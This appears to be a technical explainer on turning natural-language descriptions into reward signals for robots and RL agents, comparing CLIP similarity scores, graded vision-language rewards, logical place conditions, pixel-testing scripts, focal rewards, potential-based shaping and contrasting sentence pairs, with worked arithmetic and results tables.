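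The probability depends heavily on which other sentences are in the list. If someone adds "a robot beside a wall" and it scores 0.27, the probability of red drops to 72% for the same image, which is below the threshold. The probability also doesn't measure how well the sentences fit the image overall. An image with no floor in it might score 0.14 for "red floor" and 0.10 for "grey floor", and the probability of red would again be 98%.

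Baumli and colleagues draw the rival sentences at random from the list of goals possible in the environment. They keep these rivals fixed throughout training, so the same image always earns the same reward. The run ends as soon as the reward is 1. This kind of reward gives no guidance on the way to the goal, whereas a cosine can rise gradually as the robot gets closer.

The wording of the sentence also affects how well agents do. In one task, opening apps on a simulated Android phone, agents did better with sentences like "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than with "Open [app]". The researchers suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows and rarely give orders.

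### Yes/no answers and grades

A question-answering model can supply a reward in several ways. The program can use the probability of "yes" as the reward:

$$R = P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

TOPReward, one of the methods in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, computes the reward from the probability of the word "true" after a question about whether the task is complete. The program can also use the answer itself, giving 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", or ask for a grade, for example from 1 to 5. A question such as "Is the tile under the robot's wheels red?" can be more specific than a caption, and the program can include earlier images for comparison.

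Asking such a model directly for a score may not be the best way to use it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of rewards from language models, in which direct scores missed important details in complex environments. The best method was to ask the model which of two outcomes was better and train a reward model on the answers, but this still produced noisy rewards and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

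Speed is another constraint. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds per image for a small CLIP model and about 2 seconds per caption for a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. At those speeds, scoring 10 million images one at a time on a single processor would take 14 hours with CLIP and 231 days with captions. A one-word answer is quicker than a caption, but programs that use question-answering models usually query them only occasionally, or once at the end of a run.

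### The 2023 experiments

Rocamonde and colleagues began with two simple control problems, CartPole and MountainCar. With CLIP rewards and a baseline prompt, agents solved CartPole 100% of the time for most values of $\alpha$. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, they always failed when the simulator drew the scene in its usual abstract style. The reward correctly peaked near the top of the hill, but it rose and fell too erratically along the way for the agent to learn from it. After the researchers added realistic textures to the mountain and the car, the success rate rose to 100%.

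Next they tried to teach a simulated humanoid robot eight poses, using the raw cosine, one sentence for each pose and the first wording they tried. The robot learned five poses with 100% success: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of runs, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suggest that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot, which has round feet. CLIP probably couldn't distinguish the other two poses from ordinary standing, which they closely resemble.

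These rates come from a generous and fairly informal test. For each pose, the researchers took the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. One of them then judged 100 of its attempts, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

Success on the kneeling task also depended greatly on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The robot's body, the physics and the sentence were the same each time.

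CLIP scores the picture of a state, so anything that changes the picture can change the reward, including colours and textures the sentence doesn't mention. The researchers attribute this effect to realistic scenes being closer to the photographs CLIP learned from. For the robot on the tiles, new paint on the walls or a different lamp could change the reward for every position, including those on red tiles. Someone who puts a robot in an existing building mostly can't adjust the scenery until the scores are sensible, as the designer of a simulator can.

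Model size had a large effect too. Of four CLIP models, only the largest taught the humanoid to kneel, with 100% success against 0% for the other three. The reward itself improved more smoothly. The researchers compared it with human labels using a measure called EPIC distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two reward functions, after an adjustment that removes differences with no effect on the best policy. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.71 for unrelated rewards. It fell steadily as the models grew, but the robot's success rate jumped from 0% to 100% at the last increase in model size. A modest improvement in a reward model can therefore determine whether an agent learns anything, and it is hard to predict how good the model must be.

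Baumli and colleagues found a more gradual trend. They trained agents on CLIP's rewards alone, both on the simulated phone and in Playhouse, a simulated home where agents had to find, lift or move objects. They then evaluated the agents against the simulator's true rewards, using goals not used in training. In Playhouse, larger CLIP models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, detected success more accurately, and the agents trained with them did better. CLIP's reward stayed somewhat higher than the true reward, but both rose together throughout training.

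### Similarity rewards in 2026

Some recent methods still use CLIP but measure progress relative to the start of a run. *Reward-Zero* gives each image a value

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\cos(v_s, u) - 0.3\cos(v_s, v_0)$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding of the first image in the run. The value rises as the scene looks more like the sentence and less like the starting picture. The method adds a reward based on this value to the task's ordinary reward, with a bonus that grows as the value approaches a threshold.

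The researchers tested the value on 24 images from six successful runs in a simulator, with four stages of completion per run. It rose by a clear margin in 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next, and in all six comparisons between the first image and the last. The best captioning methods got 12 of the 18 steps right, nearly as many as CLIP, but CLIP was about 400 times faster. CLIP struggled with small objects, such as a peg that took up about 7 pixels of the image, less than the width of one of CLIP's image patches. A four-legged robot learning to walk to a target succeeded more often when the researchers added the reward to a hand-written one than with the hand-written reward alone.

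This formula can reward a robot just for changing the scene. Suppose the match with the sentence rises from 0.24 to 0.28, while the match with the first image falls from 1 to 0.85. The value rises by 0.073, and 0.045 of that comes from the image looking less like the first one. A robot that knocked over a bucket might get much of the same reward. The researchers' test couldn't detect this, because all its images came from successful runs.

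Koussios and colleagues try to make the scores more consistent by retraining about 0.2% of CLIP's parameters while the agent learns. Someone first specifies which changes to an image should not affect the reward. In CartPole, for example, a mirror image of the scene should score the same, but an upside-down one should not. Training then narrows the spread of scores among images that should match and widens it among images that should differ. For tasks where nearby states should earn similar rewards, a second version penalises sudden jumps in the score.

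The method brought the reward closer to the true one on all four tasks tested. The EPIC distance between the two fell from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole, and from 0.34 to 0.31 for a robot arm reaching for a target. Agents also learned faster than with a baseline prompt. However, the researchers started from CLIP models they had already trained on the true reward until the models could partly solve each task, and they report that the method doesn't help if the model can't interpret the scene at all. The same approach could in principle make CLIP ignore the colour of the walls, but they didn't test this.

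### Reward models that give grades

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well 22 question-answering models grade videos of real robots. A grade of 1 means the robot made no relevant change, and 5 means it met every requirement. Most collections of robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They used 45,072 examples to train two models and kept 2,831 others, which people had checked, for testing.

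The table shows the average error in grade points for some of the models. The last column covers only RoboArena, a set of 1,000 test videos. The robots in these videos succeed and fail naturally, and people assigned the original scores.

| Model | Average over all sets of videos | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
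| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training, which cut its average error by a quarter. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without the created failure examples, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

GPT-5 mini's second place may be inflated, because the researchers also used the model to help invent the failures and check their grades. On RoboArena, it did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. The general-purpose models tested all date from 2025, so the results may understate what models can do at the end of 2026.

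The researchers then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

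The rise from 5% to 10% is only one extra success because there were so few attempts. Still, the results follow the same order as the benchmark, and in simulation the researchers also found that more accurate reward models led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83).

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some basic errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt where the gripper slipped to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one where the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers prompted it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it identified the objects correctly, but its description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, apparently based on what usually happens next.

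### Checking one step at a time

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) argues that vision-language models are better at checking whether a step is complete than at judging overall progress. In the paper's system, GPT-5.5 first splits a task into steps. For each step, it writes a reward formula, based on the simulator's measurements, and a description of what the completed step looks like. During training, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, compares the camera images with the description. If it judges the step complete, the robot receives a one-time bonus and the next step's formula takes over.

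Across 75 simulated tasks, robots trained with RoboStep succeeded 49.0% of the time. Robots trained on progress scores from other vision-language models succeeded far less often, with 11.8% for the best model, 8.1% for RoboReward and 4.5% for TOPReward. But much of RoboStep's advantage may come from its formulas, which use exact measurements from the simulator, while the other methods score images. Comparing RoboStep's visual checks with exact simulator checks is a fairer test, and switching to the exact checks raised success to 58.8%. On tasks with fluids, where completion is hard to define by measurements, the visual checks did better, with 51.9% success against 39.5%.

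RoboReward's 8.1% also looks surprising next to its results on the real arm. The most likely reason is that RoboStep's robots learned from scratch, while the arm started with a policy that sometimes succeeded. RoboReward was also designed to grade short tasks after they end.

The RoboStep experiments also show that wrongly accepting an incomplete step does more harm than wrongly rejecting a completed one. The researchers replaced the visual checks with artificial ones that made errors at a chosen rate. Robots succeeded 94.0% of the time with no errors, 66.0% when the checks wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and 21.8% when they wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps. After a wrong rejection the robot can try again, but a *false positive* gives it the bonus and moves it on to a step it isn't ready for. An average error in grade points, like the one in the RoboReward benchmark, doesn't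 distinguish between the two kinds of error.

Repeated checks also make a false positive more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an incomplete step, and the errors are independent, 20 checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. This fits the results on one set of tasks, where robots succeeded 31.4% of the time when the model checked the images every 128 steps, but only 12.7% when it checked every 16.

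## Rewarding a place instead of a picture

A similarity reward depends on what the camera shows, but someone who says "go to the red mat" cares where the robot is. The reward can fail to match that goal even when the model interprets every image correctly. Suppose a red mat marks a charging point ten steps away and is in view of the robot's forward-facing camera from the start. An image with red in view scores 0.28 against the sentence, and any other image scores 0.22.

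| What the robot does | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still and looks at the mat | 100 | 28.0 |
| Drives to the mat, and the run ends there | 10 | 2.8 |
| Drives to the mat and stays, with the mat now out of view | 100 | 2.8 + 19.8 = 22.6 |

The robot earns the most reward by standing still and looking at the mat. If the run ends on arrival, the robot loses 90 steps of reward by driving there, and only a bonus of more than 25.2 would make up for that. If the run continues, the mat disappears under the robot and the score drops to 0.22. Subtracting 0.22 from every score doesn't help, because the robot then earns 6 by looking and only 0.6 by driving.

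Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used MineCLIP to reward agents in the video game Minecraft. MineCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained on YouTube videos of the game, and it scores how well the last 16 frames match a sentence. Agents trained on that score tended to "stare at" an animal from a distance instead of approaching it. In one run of the task "milk a cow", the score was 0.856 when the cow was far away, then 0.574 and 0.600 as the agent got closer.

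When the camera is on the robot, the same place can get many different scores, depending on which way the robot faces. A robot rewarded for images of red can earn the reward by looking at red without being on it. A penalty for images of red can also fail, because the robot can cross a red tile while facing a white wall.

A fixed overhead camera shows the robot and the whole floor in every image, so the robot can't raise its reward by turning. But red is now always in view, so the score has to depend on a relation ("a robot on a red mat"), which CLIP handles badly. Counting red pixels doesn't work either. If the mat covers 10,000 pixels and the robot hides 6,000 of them, the image contains the least red when the robot is in the right place. Only the reward needs the overhead view, so a policy can use the robot's own camera throughout, and the overhead camera can be removed after training.

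### Conditions on named places

One solution is to translate the sentence into a logical condition on places and leave the image out of the reward. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a system on commands paired with demonstrations. The system turns each command into a reward function instead of a list of moves, so it could carry out commands in new environments. The researchers also transferred it to a robot with a different set of actions.

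An earlier paper by several of the same researchers shows what such a condition looks like. Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, use Cleanup World, a grid of coloured rooms with toys that the agent can push around. The simulator comes with a set of true-or-false tests, such as isStar(toy), isGreen(room), toyIn(toy, room) and agentIn(room). For "Push the star to the green room", the reward is

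$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there is a toy } t \text{ and a room } r \text{ with } \text{isStar}(t) \wedge \text{isGreen}(r) \wedge \text{toyIn}(t, r) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward condition uses colour only in isGreen, which looks up the colour the simulator has stored for a room. The word "green" identifies a room, and a separate test checks what is inside it. For the mat, the condition would be isRed(tile) ∧ agentIn(tile). An agent that stands and looks at the mat for 100 steps then earns −100, and one that drives there earns −8 (−1 for each of the first nine steps and +1 for the tenth).

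The system has to learn which words go with which tests. The researchers tried a simple version that only counts words, trained on six sentences for two tasks: going to the green room and taking the star there. It interpreted "Go to green room" correctly and calculated that those words were several hundred times as likely under the first task as under the second. But it also chose the first task for "Go with the star to green", and left the star behind, because it gave too much weight to the word "go".

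Later work used better parsers. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions* reports an F1 score of 0.82 on 23 Cleanup World tasks, where 1 would mean the parser found every correct reward function and produced no wrong ones. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* replaces the demonstrations with feedback from a trainer.

All these methods need the robot's position and a list of places, with the boundaries and colour of each. A simulator already has this information, but in a real building someone has to draw the map and keep it up to date. If a cleaner moves the mat to another corner, the condition still sends the robot to the old corner.

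Language models have made the translation step much more reliable. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for warehouse robots in which an operator registers zones on a map and types instructions such as "avoid Zone A for the next thirty minutes". A language model converts each instruction into a structured rule, which an ordinary route planner follows. On 150 test commands, the best of four small models produced 142 correct rules, and the system accepted 3 wrong ones. The weakest model produced 107 correct rules and 20 wrong ones.

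Of the 40 wrong rules accepted across the four models, six left out a no-go zone or an order to keep away from people. The system checks every rule before accepting it, and in a separate test it rejected all 37 faulty inputs. It can catch a zone that doesn't exist or two rules that conflict, but a rule that leaves out a no-go zone can still pass the check.

### Programs that test the image

Without a list of places, a program can try to extract the same facts from the pixels. In *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model writes this program once, before training, so the large model doesn't have to run on every image. The researchers gave GPT-4 a picture of the starting scene and one of the finished task, and asked it to find the agent, name the relevant objects, divide the task into steps, and write a script to check each step.

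The scripts mostly rely on colour and shape. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, they identify the agent as a red shape with three corners, the key as a yellow shape with more than four corners, and the door as a yellow rectangle. They count the key as picked up if it has disappeared from the image, and the door as open if its outline has changed from roughly square to a narrower rectangle.

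Here is a similar test for "the tile under the robot is red", assuming a fixed overhead camera:

```
function tile_under_robot_is_red(image):
    robot = find_shape(image, ROBOT_COLOUR)
    if robot is missing:
        return UNKNOWN
    tile  = the tile whose outline contains centre(robot)
    floor = pixels inside tile but outside robot
    if count(floor) < 200:
        return UNKNOWN
    red_share = share of floor pixels where
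                red > 1.5 * green and red > 1.5 * blue
    return red_share > 0.6
```

The program checks the visible rim of the tile because the robot hides the middle. It also leaves out the robot's own pixels because MiniGrid's agent is red, and a script that checked the colour at the agent's position would detect red on every tile.

The designer also has to decide what reward to give for UNKNOWN. If the reward is -3 for a red tile and 0 for UNKNOWN, the robot has an incentive to cross red tiles wherever a shelf blocks the camera's view.

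Venuto and colleagues check each script on 2 runs by an expert and 100 runs of random actions. A script passes if it reports success in both expert runs and in less than a set percentage of the random runs. If it fails, GPT-4 tries again. The seven scripts for the key-and-door task took 13 failed attempts in total, and a single script to find an M-shaped block took 11.

The random runs catch crude mistakes, such as a script that reports success whenever the image contains any red, but they are less useful for catching rare ones. An error that occurs in 1% of random runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 100, and a trained agent may find it later. Random actions also seldom lead to the situations a skilled agent reaches.

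Agents could not solve a key-and-door task with only the ordinary reward for finishing, but they solved it when the scripts' rewards were added. The researchers also used the scripts to score runs by robot arms of four skill levels. The scores separated all four levels in one task, but hardly distinguished the best arm from the second best in the other two.

The method depends on a pixel test that stays correct throughout training. Venuto and colleagues report problems with shadows, overlapping objects, low resolution, and objects close in colour to the robot. They kept the colours and shapes fixed in their robot-arm tasks. To handle overlaps, they had GPT-4 save the positions of stationary objects from the first image, which works as long as those objects don't move. A person also had to combine the scripts into a single reward function.

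### Maps of where the described thing is

A vision-language model can also locate the described thing in an image. For their method, COPL, Jiang and Lu change the last layer of MineCLIP so that each image patch keeps its own embedding instead of merging into one for the whole image. They compare every patch with the name of the target, such as "cow", and with the names of other things common in Minecraft. A softmax over these words gives the probability that the patch shows a cow. The probabilities for all the patches form a *confidence map*, which shows roughly where the cow is.

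The program then cleans up the map. It sets a patch to zero if some other word fits better or if the probability of "cow" is below 0.2, and to one otherwise. The *focal reward* is the average over all patches of this map $m$ multiplied by a weight $k$ that is highest in the centre of the view:

$$r = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,k_{ij}, \qquad k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} - \frac{(j-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

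Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map in patches, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ mark its centre, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are a third of its height and width. On a map of 9 by 9 patches, a distant cow that fills one patch gives a reward of 0.002 in a corner of the view and 0.012 in the centre. If the agent walks closer until the cow fills the middle 3 by 3 patches, the reward rises to 0.103. In the "milk a cow" run where MineCLIP's own score fell, the focal reward rose from 0.029 to 0.046 and then 0.071.

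Jiang and Lu trained agents to hunt animals, which run away when hit. Each figure is the average success rate of four trained agents:

| Task | Focal reward | MineCLIP score | Reward for the kill only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 71.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 68.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Hunt a pig | 58.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Hunt a chicken | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The agents in the first two columns also received the reward for the kill. The extra weight on the centre mattered when two target animals were nearby. Without it, success at hunting cows fell from 67.0% to 14.5%, though results varied widely between agents. An agent without the centre weight can earn more by keeping both cows in view than by approaching one.

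The researchers also gave the policy the confidence map as input in place of the words. These agents succeeded in 48% of hunts for animals they had never trained on, such as llamas and horses. Agents that received word embeddings succeeded in about 12%, even though they had trained on the same focal reward.

The focal reward still scores a view, using apparent size as a proxy for distance. This works well for a cow, which the agent has to face to hit, but much less well for a mat on the floor, which looks largest just before the robot reaches it and then goes out of view. A large red wall far away can earn a higher reward than a small red mat nearby. The method also needs a model that produces good maps of the scenes in question. Jiang and Lu found that existing object detectors worked less well than the modified MineCLIP on Minecraft's blocky graphics.

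Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, infer the relations between objects from their positions. They first tried CLIP's plain score, which rose correctly as a pendulum swung upright. For the description "yellow object close to a blue object", the score rose as the objects approached each other but dropped for the image where they were closest.

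Their solution is to use CLIP only to find the objects. They apply Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image contributed most to a score, to a phrase such as "red block", and take the brightest pixel as the block's position. Simple rules then turn positions into relations:

| Relation | Rule for positions $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 is to the right of 2 | $x_1 > x_2$ |
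| 1 is on top of 2 | $\lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert < \epsilon_1$ and $y_2 < y_1 < y_2 + \epsilon_2$ |
| 1 is close to 2 | distance between them $< \epsilon$ |

The rules together require more than one camera. Checking whether one object is in front of another requires a second camera at the side, and checking "close to" requires a view from 45 degrees above, because two objects can look close from the front when one is far behind the other.

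The researchers used the rules to write captions for images of randomly placed objects and trained a new CLIP-style model on them. The reward is 1 if the goal sentence matches the current image better than the competing sentences do, and 0 otherwise. They tested this reward on three simulated tasks: pushing two pucks together, stacking one block on another, and placing one block to the right of another. Robots trained with it did as well as robots whose reward used the simulator's true positions, while robots trained with CLIP's plain score failed at all three tasks.

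The researchers then trained a single policy to imitate the trained robots, using a description of the task as input. On tasks with a blue block, which was new to the policy, it kept the blocks in the right arrangement for an average of 22 out of 100 steps. A policy without the description averaged 15.

This worked in tidy scenes with a few small blocks, and the user had to name all the objects in advance. Reducing an object to its brightest pixel also works badly for a floor. If the brightest pixel of "red floor" is in the far corner, a robot on red tiles near the camera counts as far from the red floor.

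### Paying for progress

Rewarding changes in a score instead of the score itself also stops an agent from lingering. When the robot turns from the wall to face the mat, the score rises from 0.22 to 0.28 and the robot earns 0.06. Looking at the mat for another 99 steps earns nothing more, so the total is 0.06, whereas rewarding the score itself would give about 28. The program must subtract 0.06 when the robot turns away again. Otherwise, the robot could collect 0.06 repeatedly by looking back and forth.

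*Potential-based shaping* is a precise form of this idea. A function $\Phi$, the potential, estimates how good each state is. On every move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding up these extra payments over a run of $T$ steps, each discounted in the usual way, cancels everything except the two ends:

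$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of every final state is set to zero, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. They therefore can't change which policy is best, however wrong $\Phi$ is, only how quickly the agent finds it. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* explains, Ng and colleagues established this result in 1999, and later work added the condition on final states. With a discount factor below 1, lingering slightly reduces the agent's reward. At 0.99, each step spent looking at the mat adds 0.99 × 0.28 − 0.28 = −0.0028.

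The same property means that shaping can't define a task. If the score from the sentence is the only source of reward, shaping cancels it out and leaves every policy with the same total. Some other reward has to define success, such as a test of whether the robot is on the mat. Without the zero at the end, rewards for progress do favor some policies over others, but they still depend on the picture rather than the robot's location, so a robot can earn the full reward by turning towards the mat and stopping.

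The 2026 paper tests how well this works when the vision-language model is unreliable. Small models judged which of two images from a robot-arm task was closer to the goal. The researchers trained a potential on the answers and added the shaping rewards to a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. The models were right 48% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always picking the same side. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of cases.

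Agents still learned faster with shaping than with the goal reward alone, though the gain was slight on the two tasks where the model's answers were no better than chance. When the researchers used the learned scores directly as an extra reward, without shaping, the errors held agents back on three of the five main tasks. In a further test, the researchers reversed every answer. Agents learned more slowly at first but still learned to open a door.

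When an agent is rewarded for progress, the change from one step to the next can be smaller than the noise. Jiang and Lu tried rewarding the change in their focal reward, but it did poorly, and they suspect flicker in the map was the cause. In their cow example, the focal reward rose by about 0.002 per frame as the agent approached, while one central patch wrongly switching on in a map of 160 patches adds about 0.006.

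### "Keep off the grass"

Several navigation systems from 2026 turn sentences about terrain into a *costmap*, an overhead grid that scores each cell by how undesirable it is to cross. The description then applies to places on the ground, as the person intended. Most of these systems plan a route over the map instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning.

*NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles instructions such as "avoid walking on the grass". A language model extracts the object and the rule, and an image model marks the grass in the camera picture. The system then uses laser measurements to place those pixels on the map and closes the area to a standard route planner. In tasks that required avoiding a region, the robot reached its goal and obeyed the instruction 90% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier system called BehAV. The map represents each object by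 a rectangle, so the rectangle around an L-shaped lawn could also close a path that runs inside the corner of the L.

*OVerSeeC* (2026) builds costmaps from satellite images and requests like "go over the trail, but avoid the puddle". It needs no task-specific training.

*RECAST*, a system for four-legged robots by Cho, Park and colleagues, combines a costmap with a trained network. A vision-language model rates each surface and object, and other models locate them in the image. The researchers trained the network to imitate recorded drives, without using a reward. It proposes ten paths, and the system uses the costmap to choose between them. In one night-time test, a person blocked the pavement. With the instruction "never step onto the bumpy grass", the system rejected every path and the robot stopped. With "step onto the grass if the sidewalk is blocked", it chose a path across the grass.

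In simulation, the best version of *RECAST* reached its goal in 80.0% of runs, and a version with a planner but no trained network reached it in 71.8%. When the researchers chose the path using one trained network's confidence, success fell from 77.6% to 14.1%, so success depended mostly on the map. The researchers name the image models as the main limitation, because anything those models miss never appears on the map.

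*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a system that does use reinforcement learning. Its policy receives a map of ground height and a map of risky areas produced by a vision-language model. During training, the policy incurs high penalties for paths that cross high-risk areas, wherever the robot's camera points. To keep the robot on a preferred path, the system raises the height of the grass beside the path on the map, so that the grass looks harder to cross.

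## Steering an agent away from a described feature

A program that scores how well images match "a robot on a red floor" can reward a robot for a high score or for a low one. A reward whose sign has been reversed to keep the robot off the red floor can still send it across the red tiles.

Suppose an image scores 0.28 when the robot is on a red tile and 0.22 when it is on any other tile, and the reward for each step is minus the score. The straight route has two red tiles and two grey ones, for a total reward of −1.00. The detour has six grey tiles, for a total of −1.32. The robot drives over the red tiles because every tile gives a negative reward and the detour has two more tiles. Subtracting 0.22 from every score before changing the sign gives totals of −0.12 for the straight route and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

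The next table adds a third option, in which the robot stays on its grey start tile for 100 steps:

| Reward per step | Straight | Detour | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| −score | −1.00 | −1.32 | −22.00 |
| −(score − 0.22) | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − score | 3.00 | 4.68 | 78.00 |

The robot hurries in the top row because every step loses reward, and never sets off in the bottom row because every step gains reward. The middle row has no such bias, but it gives the detour and standing still the same total reward. Seeking a feature gives the robot somewhere to go, but it can avoid a feature almost anywhere, including where it already is. A penalty therefore needs a separate reward for the task, such as a bonus for reaching the goal, which here would make the detour the better choice.

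The correction has to be accurate, because if a new lamp raises every score by more than 0.06, the two extra tiles on the detour are again penalized more than the two red ones. The corrected score is also small, so a weight of −2 on red is still too weak to make the detour worthwhile when each step carries a penalty of 1. Probabilities from competing captions cause less trouble because they are close to zero on ordinary tiles.

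Reversing the sign of the reward also changes which of the model's errors a robot can exploit. A robot rewarded for seeking red can collect reward on grey tiles that the model scores as red. If it is penalized for red instead, it can cross without penalty any red tiles that the model misses.

### Pairing a wanted and an unwanted sentence

Researchers have tried subtracting the score of a sentence that describes an unwanted state, mostly in simulated driving. *LORD* (2024) argues that large pretrained models recognise unwanted states more easily than wanted ones. For example, a collision is easier to recognise than safe driving, which can look many different ways. *DriveMind* (2025) adds that a reward without such a sentence may give credit to unsafe states that partly match the description of the wanted one.

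Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, give LORD's reward as 1 minus the similarity between the image and a sentence about a collision, which is the form in the bottom row of the table. Their own method uses *contrasting language goals*, a wanted and an unwanted sentence together:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v, u_{\text{wanted}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v, u_{\text{unwanted}})$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the image. The wanted sentence is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the unwanted one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Anything that raises the image's match with both sentences by the same amount cancels out, much as it does with a baseline prompt.

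This reward still doesn't tell the car to move, since a clear road scores the same whether the car is driving or parked. Huang and colleagues therefore use the score to set a target speed. They rescale it to a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and calculate

$$f_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{speed} - q \times \text{top speed}|}{\text{top speed}}$$

If the top speed is 30 km/h and $q$ is 0.8, the target is 24 km/h. A car going 18 km/h receives a reward of 0.8, and a parked one receives 0.2. If $q$ falls to 0, the parked car receives the full reward of 1. The method multiplies this speed reward by three other numbers, which measure how well the car keeps to the centre of the lane, points along the road and holds a steady line.

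The rescaling maps raw scores from −0.03 to 0 onto the range from 0 to 1 and clips anything outside. A range that ends at 0 suggests most images matched the collision sentence at least as well as the clear-road sentence. The reward would then depend on which images match the clear-road sentence less badly than others.

The researchers trained cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, among 20 other vehicles. An episode ended at a collision, after 3 km of driving, or when the car left its lane or got stuck. These are averages over three training runs for each reward, measured at the end of training:

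| Reward | Speed (km/h) | Distance per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, plus speed and lane keeping | 17.4 | 1,780 m | 68% | 2.5 |
| Unwanted sentence only (LORD) | 0.08 | 4.9 m | 9.5% | 2,904 |
| Unwanted sentence, plus speed | 18.1 | 817 m | 92% | 5.4 |
| Wanted sentence with a baseline prompt | 0.15 | 7.5 m | 16% | 918 |

LORD's reward led to the smallest share of episodes with a collision, but the car hardly moved. This fits the arithmetic on the tiles, because a reward that is positive at every step favours staying put when a crash ends the run. On ten test routes, cars trained with both sentences reached the destination 93% of the time, compared with 67% for those trained on the unwanted sentence plus speed. Cars in the other two groups never reached it.

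It is hard to tell how much the wanted sentence contributed. The fairest comparison is between the two rewards that include speed, but only one of them also includes lane keeping.

A fixed pair of sentences covers only the dangers it mentions. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adds pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to the traffic and varies the sentence describing what to avoid according to the scene. A small detector checks the front camera for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals. When it finds one, a question-answering model generates a description from three recent frames, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP scores how well the camera image matches that description, and the program subtracts the score from the reward. The reward also still uses the fixed pair and includes a large penalty for collisions. These models run only during training.

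The researchers retrained the 2024 method in the same traffic for comparison:

| | Fixed pair (2024 method) | With changing descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes with a collision | 40.7% | 19.0% |
| Distance per training episode | 807 m | 1,347 m |
| Test routes completed | 40% | 57% |
| Collision speed in tests | 10.09 km/h | 1.75 km/h |
| Collisions per test episode | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In tests, the new method's cars hit things twice as often but at much lower speeds. Neither difference is reliable, because each figure is the average of only three training runs, which varied widely. The standard deviation of the new method's collision speed was 3.02 km/h, larger than the average.

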